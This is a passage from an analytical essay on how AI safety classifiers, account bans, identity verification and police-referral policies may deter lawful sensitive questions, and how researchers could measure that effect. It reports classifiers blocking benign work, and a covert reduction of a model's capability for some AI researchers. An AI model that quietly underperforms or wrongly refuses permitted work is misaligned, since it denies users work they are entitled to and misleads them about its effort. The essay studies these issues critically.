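Anthropic also defines a false positive more narrowly than a lawful user might, counting only blocks on uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Fable still falls back to a weaker answer on requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, because knowledge used in medicine can also help someone make a weapon. Live vaccines require scientists to grow the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. If a vaccine researcher asked a lawful question and got a weaker answer for this reason, Anthropic would count the block as correct.

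Anthropic found that Fable 5 itself very rarely refused harmless prompts in tests on usage rules, user wellbeing and bias. This is encouraging for people who ask about distress or drugs, but it does not show how often software flags such chats for staff to read. The biology and cybersecurity figures do not show this either, because a classifier that recognises virology has a different task from one that looks for violent intent.

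### Who complains

Claude Code users filed reports about Fable 5 soon after its release. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists the titles of several reports. One user said the model would not help edit an application security architect's résumé, another reported blocks on benign messages, and a third asked Anthropic to allow work on laboratory management software. The article's title is misleading, because the 5% covers every intervention, not just blocked greetings. The reports give only the users' side. Still, a résumé only describes security work, so the block suggests that the classifier reacted to the subject rather than the user's purpose.

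Anthropic had also limited what Fable 5 would do for some AI researchers without telling them, and it reversed course after they accused it of "secret sabotage", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. A hidden limit cannot deter users from a subject if they don't know about it, but once the practice becomes known, they may suspect interference behind any poor answer, even on subjects where there is none.

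Public complaints probably misrepresent who is wrongly flagged, refused or banned. A programmer can post a blocked request without embarrassment, and the company can see from the post what went wrong. Someone wrongly flagged while writing about violent thoughts would have to publish those thoughts to make the same complaint.

### Bans and reversals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous half-year. It has also published figures for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025, later update). No AI Lockout, a campaign against account closures, reproduces the official appeal figures for late 2025.

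| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

People appealed 3.5% of bans, about the same share as before, but their appeals succeeded three times as often. Anthropic may have started making more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become quicker to correct them.

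The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.4% of the bans. This understates the error rate if many people with a good case never appealed. The number of mistaken bans is probably far below the 1.2 million implied by applying the 10.6% success rate of appeals to every ban, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. Many of the uncontested bans could also be of fake accounts, which Anthropic says some groups run in networks to copy its models' abilities on an industrial scale.

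These totals do not show how many people lost an account over a lawful sensitive query. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service and for using Claude from unsupported countries, and it does not break the totals down by reason. A traveller banned for logging in from an unsupported country would be counted with a nurse banned for asking about overdoses. The numbers may still deter people, because a user who reads that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months cannot tell how many were like their own.

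### What a mistaken block teaches

Most people will never read these statistics, but will learn from their own experience. In the earlier example, a woman wants to ask how many of her father's tablets would kill him, and she will ask only if she thinks the chance of being misread is below 1 in 500. Suppose she starts with an estimate of 1 in 1,000, held as firmly as if she had seen one mistake in 1,000 conversations. One mistaken block would raise her estimate to 2 in 1,001, almost exactly the point at which she would stop asking. If she held her initial estimate only as firmly as if it came from 100 conversations, the same block would raise it to about 1 in 90.

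Not every block is a step towards a ban. Anthropic's announcement about biology describes a fallback only as a change of model and mentions no penalty for the account. But a user who sees a notice that safety software has intervened may not know this. A warning about the account itself would give her much more reason to worry.

Users can also keep avoiding a topic after the reason for avoiding it is gone. Someone who stopped asking Fable about her medical tests in June would not have discovered in August that the classifier had improved, because she was no longer asking. Reducing false positives may therefore bring back fewer questions than the original mistakes drove away. Users who keep asking, by contrast, regularly see that most questions cause no trouble. This is a prediction about how people learn, and it still needs testing.

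A ban is more serious than a refusal, though less so than some users may fear. Anthropic says that people whose personal accounts it has banned under its Usage Policy can still log in to export their data or delete the account, so they need not lose years of stored chats. But they can't use the assistant while they wait for a reply to their appeal, which can be serious for someone who relies on it for work. No AI Lockout complains that a public post can sometimes get a company to review its decision, while ordinary users can only fill in a form and hear nothing back. If so, the users least willing to discuss their chats in public have the least chance of getting a mistake corrected.

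### Identification in exchange for fewer blocks

Companies have begun to offer versions of their models with looser safeguards to professionals whose work resembles misuse. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access for security workers. Defense Access covers tasks such as analysing malicious software and is the only level open to individuals, who need a paid plan. Organisations can also apply for Red Team Access, which allows authorised attacks on computer systems to test their defences. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

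Individual applicants need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. They also describe their security work and accept the programme's terms. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and people it turns down can reapply after seven days.

Anthropic warns members that its classifiers may still block permitted work even after approval. In September it emailed an approved customer instructions for reporting a suspected false positive through a form (email reproduced in Fintable, 2026). The form is a useful way to correct mistakes because the company already knows who the customer is and what work it has approved, so it can judge the block on more than the text of one conversation.

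Anthropic runs a similar Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, both programmes give members access to Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with safeguards adjusted for their work. OpenAI has also limited a security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to users it has vetted, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*.

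These programmes ask for identification from people who may have good reasons not to give it. A researcher who investigates a government's spyware may work under a pseudonym. To join, she would have to attach her legal name to a record of her most suspicious-looking questions. By default, the cyber programme requires data retention and, according to Anthropic, human review of automated safety flags. Verification lowers the chance that the company will misread her (Schauer's p) but increases the harm to her if the record gets out (his c), so she gains only if p falls by a larger factor than c rises.

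Many professionals would give up little privacy by applying, because they already work under their own names and a paid account is usually linked to a payment card. Anthropic's earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with a zero-retention agreement. Organisations with an exemption for Anthropic's most capable models can now join without giving up that exemption, which helps a bank or a hospital far more than a researcher working alone.

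Identity checks can also exclude people who are willing to go through them. Anthropic considers whether someone could force an organisation to hand over its access, so a legitimate security team in a repressive country may be refused because of its government. Blockport reports that accounts can be banned for failing the identity checks Anthropic requires for certain features, which gives nervous users another reason to avoid the checks.

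Professional verification helps people with private reasons for asking even less. Novelists researching a poisoning and women worried about a miscarriage have no security or laboratory work to verify, so neither of Anthropic's programmes would make their questions less likely to be misread.

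## How to measure the effect on an AI assistant

A company can count the sensitive questions people ask its assistant, but not the ones they decide not to ask. A drop in flagged conversations does not isolate the chilling effect, because it combines deterred misuse with lawful questions that people dropped or took elsewhere. Researchers therefore have to estimate what people would have asked under different monitoring, usually by comparing similar groups that are monitored differently.

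### The quantity to estimate

The target is the change in lawful sensitive queries that monitoring causes, net of substitution. Let A be the number of such queries that a group of people puts to the assistant in a month, and E the number that the same people take elsewhere. With the subscript 0 for weaker monitoring and 1 for stronger, the number of questions that people drop altogether is

C = (A₀ + E₀) − (A₁ + E₁).

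If stronger monitoring cuts questions to the assistant from 100 to 80 and raises questions elsewhere from 40 to 55, people ask the assistant 20 fewer questions but only 5 fewer overall.

Researchers also have to define what they mean by weaker monitoring. A company is unlikely to switch off its misuse classifiers for an experiment, so researchers will mostly estimate the effect of a single change, such as a news report, a notice or a shorter retention period. These estimates are useful to a company choosing between safeguards, but they leave out people who stopped asking questions years ago because of monitoring.

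Researchers cannot read users' intentions, so they cannot directly tell whether a fall in questions reflects deterred misuse or deterred legitimate use. They can reduce this problem by counting questions on topics where misuse is barely possible, such as miscarriage, an HIV test result or a parent's drinking. Deterred misuse could hardly explain a fall in those questions. Questions about pathogens or weapons need a separate count, because a fall there could have either cause. People probably fear a police report least when they ask about harmless topics, so the result may understate how much they hold back about violent thoughts. Studies should also score how much users disclose, since some people still ask but leave out details.

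### A triple difference around a dated event

OpenAI's August 2025 statement on police referral and the Florida arrest each made monitoring more salient on a known date. An interrupted time series would attribute to monitoring anything else that changed at the same moment. A triple difference removes much of that error by comparing before with after, sensitive topics with neutral ones, and users who were more exposed to the news with users who were less exposed. Let S and N be the weekly numbers of sensitive and neutral conversations, and let Δ ln be the change in the logarithm from before to after. The estimate is

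δ = (Δ ln S − Δ ln N, exposed users) − (Δ ln S − Δ ln N, less exposed users).

Logarithms turn the changes into approximate percentages, which keeps the much larger neutral topics from swamping the sensitive ones. With invented figures:

| Weekly conversations | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed users, sensitive | 200,000 | 190,000 | −5% |
| Exposed users, neutral | 10,000,000 | 10,300,000 | +3% |
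| Less exposed users, sensitive | 100,000 | 101,000 | +1% |
| Less exposed users, neutral | 5,000,000 | 5,100,000 | +2% |

Among exposed users, sensitive conversations fell by about 8% relative to neutral ones. They also fell by about 1% among users the news hardly reached, so the estimated effect of the news is a fall of about 7%. Without the news, exposed users would have had about 204,000 sensitive conversations a week, or 14,000 more than they did.

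*Decomposing Triple-Differences Regression under Staggered Adoption* (2023) describes this logic as subtracting a placebo comparison from the main one. If a company relaxes its biology classifier in the week of the arrest, health questions may rise relative to questions about spreadsheets, but this should happen in both groups and cancel out. In *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators*, Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna (2025) explain that sensitive and neutral topics may follow different trends, but the method assumes that without the event the gap between those trends would have changed equally in both groups. An arrest in Florida could break this assumption by prompting Floridians to ask about the law on threats, which would raise the count of sensitive questions in the exposed group alone and hide part of the chilling effect.

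Finding a less exposed group is difficult. It could be users in countries whose newspapers ignored the arrest, or it could be business customers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), eligible customers get zero data retention on two recent models until a system that stores data in the customer's own cloud is ready. Their employees have less reason to fear the AI company, but they may fear their employer instead. Few people would also use a work account for sensitive personal questions, such as questions about a miscarriage.

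The news may also affect the comparison groups. Some less exposed users will hear about the arrest, and some exposed users will stop using the assistant for anything, which lowers the neutral count too. Both effects make the estimate too small. If the arrest drove away 2% of all exposed users' conversations and a further 7% of the sensitive ones, the design would detect only the 7%. *Three's a crowd* (2026) offers a correction for such spillovers, but it requires a group that the event did not affect at all, and a widely reported arrest may leave no such group.

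Researchers often add control variables, such as age or past use, to make the groups more comparable. *Matched Triple-Differences* (Liu, 2026) shows that the two usual ways of adding them to the regression do not in general recover the true effect. The choice of method can change the conclusion. When Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna studied China's emissions trading scheme, they found a significant effect on the share of low-carbon patents with the standard regression, but a smaller effect that was not significant with their corrected method. They also warn against pooling all the groups that a treatment has not yet reached, which researchers might be tempted to do if news of an arrest spreads from country to country.

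Even a well-run triple difference leaves out substitution, because it relies on the assistant's own logs.

### Randomised notices and retention periods

A company can create a comparison group by randomly choosing which accounts see a notice. Festic and colleagues randomised reminders of surveillance but mostly measured how comfortable people said they felt. An AI company could also observe what users in each group go on to ask.

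To isolate the effect of safety monitoring, the experiment would show some users a short notice that software scans chats, that staff may read flagged ones and that the company may, in rare cases, tell the police. Others would see an equally long notice about model training, and the rest would see no notice. If sensitive questions fell more after the monitoring notice than after the training notice, general unease about data could not easily explain the difference. Comparison with the users who saw no notice would show how much any interruption puts people off.

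The company could also randomize retention. When a reviewer dismisses a flag, it could delete the text and the classifier score immediately for a random half of accounts and keep them for the other half. It would tell only some users in each half which rule applies to them. Comparing the informed users in the two halves would measure the effect of promising deletion. Uninformed users should ask the same questions under either rule, so a difference between them would point to a fault in the experiment.

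Random assignment does not protect the experiment from everything that happens afterwards:

- Some people will close their accounts after reading the notice. If the company analyses only those who stay, it leaves out the most frightened, so it has to count everyone it assigned and record zero questions for those who left.
- Someone will post a screenshot of the notice. Once users in the other groups have seen it, the groups become more alike and the measured effect shrinks.
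- A user who has learned about police referral cannot unlearn it. Repeated randomisation works for brief reminders, but a company announcing a fact should assign each person only once.
- Users who already knew about human review learn nothing from the notice and may have changed their habits long ago.

The experiment would also have to run for months, since a reaction in the first week may be mostly surprise.

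### How many conversations it takes

Small changes in a rare kind of conversation require a great deal of data. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

conversations, where p is the average share of sensitive conversations in the two groups and d is the difference between them. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.9%, p is 0.0195 and d is 0.001, which gives about 306,000 independent conversations per group.

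The rarer a topic is, the more conversations it takes to detect a fall in its share of use. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of American conversations concerned elections or voting, and that in about 0.01% the user asked Claude whom or what to vote for. Detecting a 5% fall in a topic as common as elections would take about 1.2 million conversations per group, while detecting the same fall in one as rare as requests for voting advice would take about 62 million.

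The formula assumes that every conversation is independent, but one person with a chronic illness may have fifty conversations about it. If each user contributes m conversations, the required number grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ runs from 0, if a user's conversations are no more alike than those of strangers, to 1, if they are all of the same kind. With 20 conversations per user and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Each group then needs about 887,000 conversations, from some 44,000 users.

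A few heavy users can make an estimate much less precise than the number of records suggests. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, linked the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 people to their records on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. ChatGPT had helped with 1.00% of 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted ones. Allowing for this concentration, the margin of error runs from 0.72% to 1.32%, about 13 times as wide as it would be if the submissions were independent. The data were therefore about as informative as 4,200 independent submissions.

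A company with hundreds of millions of users can still reach such numbers easily. It can also reduce noise by comparing each user's share of sensitive questions before and after the notice.

### Following people to other services

Researchers need a record of what people do outside the assistant to tell whether those people dropped a question or took it elsewhere. They could recruit a panel whose members install software that logs their use of several assistants and search engines.

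Sehgal and colleagues collected histories from ChatGPT alone, although 76.5% of the people they analysed also used another chatbot more than once a month. In a study of chilling effects, researchers with data from only one chatbot would mistake many questions that people took elsewhere for questions they stopped asking. Even a panel that tracked many chatbots would miss questions that people asked a model running on their own computer, asked a pharmacist by phone or typed on a borrowed laptop, so researchers need to ask about those in a survey.

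Recruitment may distort the result more. Of the 2,884 people who qualified for the original ChatGPT study, 767 completed it and donated their chat history. In a panel about surveillance, those who refuse are likely to include the people most afraid of being watched. When Sehgal and colleagues later asked the 767 for their Prolific records, those who agreed and those who did not had used ChatGPT about equally often. This is somewhat reassuring, but everyone in both groups had already shared their chats once, and the groups could still have differed greatly in how much they used ChatGPT for sensitive subjects.

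The panel is also a form of surveillance. Members may avoid embarrassing searches because researchers are recording them, and donated histories lack any chats that people deleted beforehand. Software that labels topics on the member's own device and sends out only weekly counts would reduce both the privacy risk and the inhibition. Recording text that people type and then erase before sending would come closest to capturing unasked questions, but it would also collect what they had decided to keep to themselves.

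Panels are too small to detect a slight chilling effect. Two groups of 1,000 people who each have 20 conversations a month, 2% of them sensitive, would produce about 400 sensitive conversations per group. A 5% fall in one group would be 20 conversations, less than the difference between the groups that chance alone would typically produce. Panels are better for estimating what share of lost questions people ask elsewhere after a large shock, such as a warning or a ban. Researchers could then apply that share to the loss measured in a company's much larger experiment, provided that people who lose an account behave roughly like people who read a notice.

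### Admitting to a withheld question

Asking people directly whether they have held back questions from an AI assistant may miss some who have, because someone who fears being reported may not want to tell an interviewer. A list experiment lets respondents avoid revealing their answer to any single statement. Researchers show a random half of the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many are true. The other half see the same four statements plus a fifth, such as "In the past month I decided not to ask an AI assistant a lawful question because I feared the company might report me." The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people for whom the fifth statement is true.

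If 1,000 people with the short list report an average of 1.80 true statements, and 1,000 with the long list report 1.92, the estimate is 12%. Nobody has revealed which statements apply to them, except those who say that all five do or that none does.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, give its variance as

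V = [π(1 − π) + 4v + 4c] / (N − 1),

where π is the true share, N the number of respondents, v the variance of the harmless count, and c the covariance between that count and the sensitive answer. With the average values from past studies, 0.75 for v and 0.025 for c, the standard error in the example is 4.0 percentage points. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 20%. A direct question to the same 2,000 people would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. For a trait that half the population shares, Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment needs 28,000 respondents to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. Giving everyone two different lists, with the sensitive statement in only one of them, roughly halves the variance.

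A direct question may therefore be better unless many people would lie. With 2,000 respondents, a list experiment is more accurate only if direct answers are off by more than about 4 points, and Blair and colleagues found that this bias is typically below 10 points. A list experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between groups only if the difference exceeds 20 points, so it probably could not show whether people in states that ban abortion withhold more than others.

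Survey answers also depend on who asks the questions. Blair and colleagues propose that people distort their answers when they have in mind someone who could learn the answer, would prefer a particular one, and could punish them for giving another. An AI company that surveys its own users about fear of being reported fits that description closely, while a university does not.

List experiments also don't correct for forgetting. Sehgal and colleagues asked a separate sample of 2,500 Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI to help with a study. About 11% said so directly, and a double list experiment put the share at 14%, a difference that chance could explain. Yet the donated histories showed that 68% of the 408 ChatGPT users had done it at least once. All 408 used ChatGPT every week, compared with only about 63% of the surveyed workers, but this doesn't fully explain the gap. Some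 people had probably forgotten, or did not think that one quick question counted as help. A question that someone never asked is even easier to forget, and no chat history records it.

The method also counts people, although the aim is to count questions. Researchers could give another random group a second version of the list that adds "and I did not look for the answer anywhere else" to the sensitive statement. The difference between the two versions' results would give a rough estimate of how many people looked elsewhere instead, though with an even wider margin of error.

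### Counting topics without reading chats

The triple difference and the randomised notice both require counting sensitive conversations. Having staff read more chats would be a poor way to do this, because the study is about users' fear of human readers. Clio, a tool built by Anthropic, can do much of the counting (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). Claude reads each conversation in a sample and notes features such as its topic, leaving out private details. Software groups similar topics and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. Claude then writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a final automated check removes summaries that still contain private information. Analysts receive the summaries and counts. In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category.

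Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) advises researchers using the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to measure how common something is with fixed categories, because grouping the same data twice produces different groups. A chilling study could have Claude answer a multiple-choice question about every conversation, such as whether the user asks about abortion, drugs or violent thoughts. This would also catch sensitive questions inside longer chats, which the grouping method can miss because it assigns each conversation to only one topic. About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several.

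When a topic is rare, even small labelling errors make a fall in its share of conversations much harder to detect. If Claude recognises 94% of sensitive conversations and wrongly labels 1% of the others as sensitive, a fall in the true share from 2.0% to 1.9% appears as a fall from 2.86% to about 2.77%. The relative fall then appears to be about 3% instead of 5%, and detecting it takes about 506,000 conversations per group instead of 306,000.

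Clio has limits as a tool for measuring chilling effects. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot establish what a user intends, so it cannot show that a query was lawful. Anthropic warns that Clio's descriptions tend to assume the worst, so a frightened question about an overdose could look like misuse. Its minimum group sizes hide rare subjects. Each outside study in a recent pilot drew its own random sample from personal accounts, so researchers could not follow the same people over time or use business customers as a less exposed comparison group. Clio did not support analysis by location in 2024, but Anthropic's October 2026 figures for American conversations show that it can now separate at least one country.

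Anthropic could compare conversations from before and after an arrest. It has already sampled conversations from before and after a model release for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. At the 2024 estimate of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, the computing needed to analyse two groups of 306,000 would cost about $300.

### Consent, access and the unwelcome answer

An experiment on monitoring notices could injure people, for example by deterring someone from asking about heavy bleeding. One safeguard is to test only notices that are true and that the company intends to show everyone. The company could then introduce the notice to randomly chosen groups a few weeks apart, so that the experiment changes only when people learn about the monitoring. The researchers should agree in advance to stop if urgent health questions fall sharply.

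Asking for consent creates another difficulty, because people who know that a study concerns monitoring will think about monitoring. Nezhad and colleagues had approval from a university ethics board to tell their ten participants about the study's privacy aims only afterwards. A company that tests its own product may not have to answer to such a board, and its users have not volunteered for a study. Independent ethical review and a public explanation once the study ends would be a reasonable minimum.

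The counting can also cause unease, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find Clio invasive. Anthropic also runs Clio for safety purposes without the minimum group sizes, and authorised staff can link those results to accounts. Research runs keep the protections, but Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that the company passes aggregated evidence of rule-breaking to its Safeguards team. An outside group at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's published results and failed. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues that this audit assumed too weak an attacker and that Clio's layered filters offer no formal guarantee of privacy.

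The pilot shows what independent researchers can currently do. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, though none studied whether monitoring deters people. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and ran the analyses itself, and found that the process was slow and took a lot of staff time. It could review the teams' work for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that would help people break its rules, but had no other say over the findings. With a sample of that size, split into two equal groups, researchers could detect a fall from 2.0% to about 1.84%, but not the fall to 1.9%.

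A company has reasons not to study whether monitoring deters its users. Tamkin and colleagues mention competitive pressure against releasing any usage data. A finding that millions of people had stopped asking about their health would also give critics, regulators and rival services a figure to quote, and a plaintiff could demand the study in a lawsuit. A finding of almost no effect would be good publicity. If companies publish only findings of little or no effect, readers will underestimate the effect, so an outside team should register its method beforehand and have the right to publish whatever it finds.

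A company that wanted a low estimate of the chilling effect could easily get one by making the monitoring harder to notice. Users might ask sensitive questions again because they no longer knew that anyone could read their conversations. Any published estimate should therefore include a measure of how many users know about flags, human review and referral.

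## Published rules and notices to users

A company that explains its monitoring will reassure users who had imagined something worse and alarm users who had never thought about being monitored. Whether users ask more or fewer lawful questions overall depends on what the company tells them and when they see it.

### Uncertainty and reminders

People who want companies to publish more argue that uncertainty can make even lawful users over-cautious. Cheon and colleagues argue on similar grounds that publishing specific criteria for police referral may reduce the chilling effect. They acknowledge that their evidence is an analogy from research on government surveillance, which did not test whether clearer rules would have brought back readers and searchers who had been deterred.

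The argument against notices is that they also remind users of monitoring. The share of a user's lawful sensitive questions that monitoring deters is the chance that she thinks about monitoring when deciding whether to ask, multiplied by the chance that she then drops the question. A good explanation lowers the second chance, but showing it to her raises the first.

The same explanation of monitoring can help in one place and do harm in another, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a user thinks about monitoring 10% of the time and drops 30% of her questions when she does, for an overall loss of 3%. After reading a clear explanation once, she might think about monitoring 12% of the time but drop only 15% of her questions when she does, which cuts the loss to 1.8%. If the explanation instead appears above every chat and she thinks about monitoring 80% of the time, still dropping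 15% of her questions when she does, the loss is 12%. With the banner in place, she would have to drop fewer than 3.75% of her questions when thinking about monitoring to ask more than she did with no explanation.

In experiments, Swiss participants became less comfortable after reading articles that described how collected data might hurt someone. Austrian students who learned plain facts about data collection reported fewer chilling effects over time. In Kazakhstan, a bare assurance of confidentiality made no measurable difference. A factual account of what the company does therefore seems safer than a warning about an arrest and more useful than a promise that chats are safe. This ranking is tentative because none of these experiments tested a notice from an AI company.

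Information that people look up themselves mostly reaches those who are already worried, so it can lower q while hardly changing a. A notice sent to everyone also reaches the many users who don't know that staff may read chats, and some of them will ask less. That is a real loss, but before the notice these users were running a risk that nobody had explained to them.

### Five parts of an information flow

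Cheon and colleagues use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, to work out what companies should publish. Under this theory, information should move according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not an employer.

Nissenbaum describes an information flow by its sender, recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it moves, such as confidentiality or consent. Changing any of these creates a different flow that needs its own justification. When software scans a chat for danger, the purpose changes from answering the user to detecting risk. When staff read the chat, a person becomes the recipient. If they send it to the police, the police become the recipient,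 and account details may be sent too. When prosecutors use it, the purpose changes from prevention to punishment. Cheon and colleagues compare each stage with the original conversation, so a company can't justify a large change by dividing it into small steps.

To decide which changes are acceptable, Cheon and colleagues look at counselling, email and social media. Counsellors and email providers must generally keep confidences but may break them in an emergency. Social media companies monitor posts under their own rules, because people write posts for others to read. Cheon and colleagues draw mainly on counselling and email, because a chat with an assistant is not meant for anyone else to read.

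Each of the resulting eight criteria is required, presumptive or recommended. A referral that fails a required criterion is unjustified. A referral may fail a presumptive criterion only under a narrow exception that the company has published beforehand. A recommended criterion adds protection but is not essential.

| Criterion | Strength | What the six companies' documents disclose |
|---|---|---|
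| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referral to this |
| Imminent harm | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referral to this |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | No company requires it |
| Judgement based on facts in the chat, with human review and published deciding factors | Required | Only OpenAI states that people decide, and no company publishes the deciding facts |
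| Suitable recipient, with self-harm cases kept from the police | Recommended | Only OpenAI separates the two |
| Minimum necessary information | Required | Only Microsoft mentions a limit, which it calls "limited information" |
| Separate control over using the chat to punish its author | Recommended, for the state | Not assessed |
| Notice to users | Required in advance, recommended after a referral | Only OpenAI publishes both its criteria and its procedure, and no company promises notice afterwards |

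The audit covered 27 public documents that Cheon and colleagues collected in October 2026 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Three of the researchers separately judged 48 combinations of company and condition, and all three agreed on 41. They point out that this level of agreement shows they applied their guidelines consistently but doesn't show that the guidelines are sound.

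No company disclosed what facts lead it to refer a user to the police, when it makes exceptions, or whether it tells the user afterwards. Anthropic reserves the right in its consumer terms to report users to law enforcement "at our sole discretion". Google and xAI have only general clauses on sharing user data, which do not mention the police.

OpenAI's better result depends on how its documents are read. Its April 2026 safety notice covers imminent risks to other people, but its privacy policy, updated in September, still allows sharing with governments to protect rights and property. The researchers first treated such broad clauses as the scope that companies had reserved for themselves. They then gave priority to documents written specifically about referral and reassessed seven of the 48 combinations. Under the original rule, no company would count as having narrowed its referrals. OpenAI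 could resolve this by adding a sentence to its privacy policy that makes referrals of conversations subject to the safety notice.

### Is the starting point fair?

Contextual integrity usually takes its norms from what people in a setting already expect. AI chats are too new to have settled norms, so Cheon and colleagues choose the norm that companies must justify any use of conversations other than providing answers. They state that this is a moral choice, not something they observed among users.

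The choice of baseline affects who has the burden of proof. Someone who started from social media would see company monitoring as normal and expect users to show why a particular report was wrong. Research on users does not settle the question, since the users Tran and colleagues surveyed considered their chats sensitive but did not single out government access as worse. The baseline also starts from the user's confidence in the assistant, although a potential victim has an interest in how the company handles a threat.

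Cheon and colleagues accept scanning and human review to prevent abuse, as long as companies disclose the scope and standards. They apply their strict conditions only when a company passes chats to the state. At that point, even someone who prefers the social media comparison has reason to put the burden on the company, because the company knows its own standards and the user risks an arrest that is hard to undo.

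Cheon and colleagues also chose how strong to make each requirement. They compare three sets of American rules on disclosure in emergencies: the health privacy law HIPAA, the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. All three require imminence in some form, but the researchers make it a default that can be overridden, so that a company can report someone who has bought a gun for an attack but set no date. They also treat human review as indispensable, though none of the three sets of rules requires it. Both decisions are sensible, but they come from the researchers' own judgement about errors and harm, not from the legal comparison.

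Applied literally, the framework means that none of the six companies could currently justify any referral, because it requires them to publish the deciding factors and none has done so. Few people would accept that conclusion. It would rule out reporting a man who writes that he will attack a named person tonight with a knife he has, which Cheon and colleagues themselves give as a clear case for referral. Advance publication makes more sense as a duty that applies to a company's policy as a whole than as a condition for each referral. A company that neglects this duty deserves criticism, but it should still report such a threat.

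### Rules that an attacker can read

Publishing exact thresholds could show dangerous people how to stay below them. This is a strong objection to publishing details of the detection system, because someone who knew the phrases that trigger a flag, the cut-off score, or the number of flags that leads to a human review could test messages until they passed.

Cheon and colleagues ask companies to publish the facts that matter once a person is reading the chat, such as a target, a weapon, a date or preparations. An attacker gains little from learning that naming a victim and a weapon is likely to lead to a report, because he could have guessed it. OpenAI has also already announced that it may refer a user who leaves out the target, means and timing. A lawful user who has been venting about her boss gains more, because she learns that anger without preparation isn't enough for a report.

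An exemption for fiction would be easier to abuse, since an attacker could call his plan a novel. Companies can reduce this risk by publishing worked examples of how reviewers weigh context, without promising immunity to any kind of text. In examples from Cheon and colleagues, someone who writes "I want to kill them" in anger, with no means, timing or preparation, should not be referred. Someone who has bought a gun to carry out an attack may be referred, even without a date or place, if a reviewer confirms the intent and a realistic possibility of acting on it. If someone threatens to kill his family and then himself, the police should be told about the danger to the family, and crisis support should handle the suicide risk.

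Companies already publish comparable detail about alerts that do not go to the police. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature can notify a person the user has chosen if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI promises that trained staff will review every alert, aims to finish each review within an hour, and leaves the chat out of the message. Meta tells parents that when a teenager's intention is ambiguous, it will err on the side of alerting them. By publishing a similar sentence about police referral, a company would tell lawful users whether it would rather refer too many cases or too few, without giving attackers useful information.

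Public rules also let outsiders hold a company accountable for following them. Geist argues that OpenAI should be judged on its process and whether the company followed it, and notes that Canada's AI minister had to call in executives to learn what the process was.

### Telling people afterwards

Christakis recommends that companies notify users, where feasible, when a conversation goes to a human reviewer, or give them a log of which categories of people have had access. Users now mostly learn of a flag when it leads to a block, a warning or a ban. If reviewers correctly dismissed 95 of 100 flags on lawful chats and wrongly acted on five, the public would hear only about those five.

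Suppose a reviewer reads a user's account of a violent dream and takes no action. Notifying her would show her that the company understood her, but also that a stranger read the account. Penney's work suggests that such a personal message could inhibit her more than any general policy. If the company instead listed reviews in a log that users could open when they wanted, worried users could check it and everyone else would be spared an alarming email. Entries should appear only after the company has closed the case, so that they don't warn someone who is planning an attack.

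Notifying users after a police referral is easier to defend. Five of the six companies that Cheon and colleagues audited have a policy of telling users when a government requests their data, and Google says that if an emergency delays this notice, it will send it afterward. None does the same for reports it makes on its own initiative. Cheon and colleagues propose that companies notify the user once the danger has passed, unless this would obstruct an investigation, increase the risk or break the law, and that they record why any notice was delayed or withheld.

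Most of the people the rule would help would never receive a notice. Users now learn nothing from not receiving one, but under the rule they could take it, after a known delay, as fairly good evidence that the company had not reported them. If a company refers users as rarely as OpenAI does, sending the notices would take little effort.

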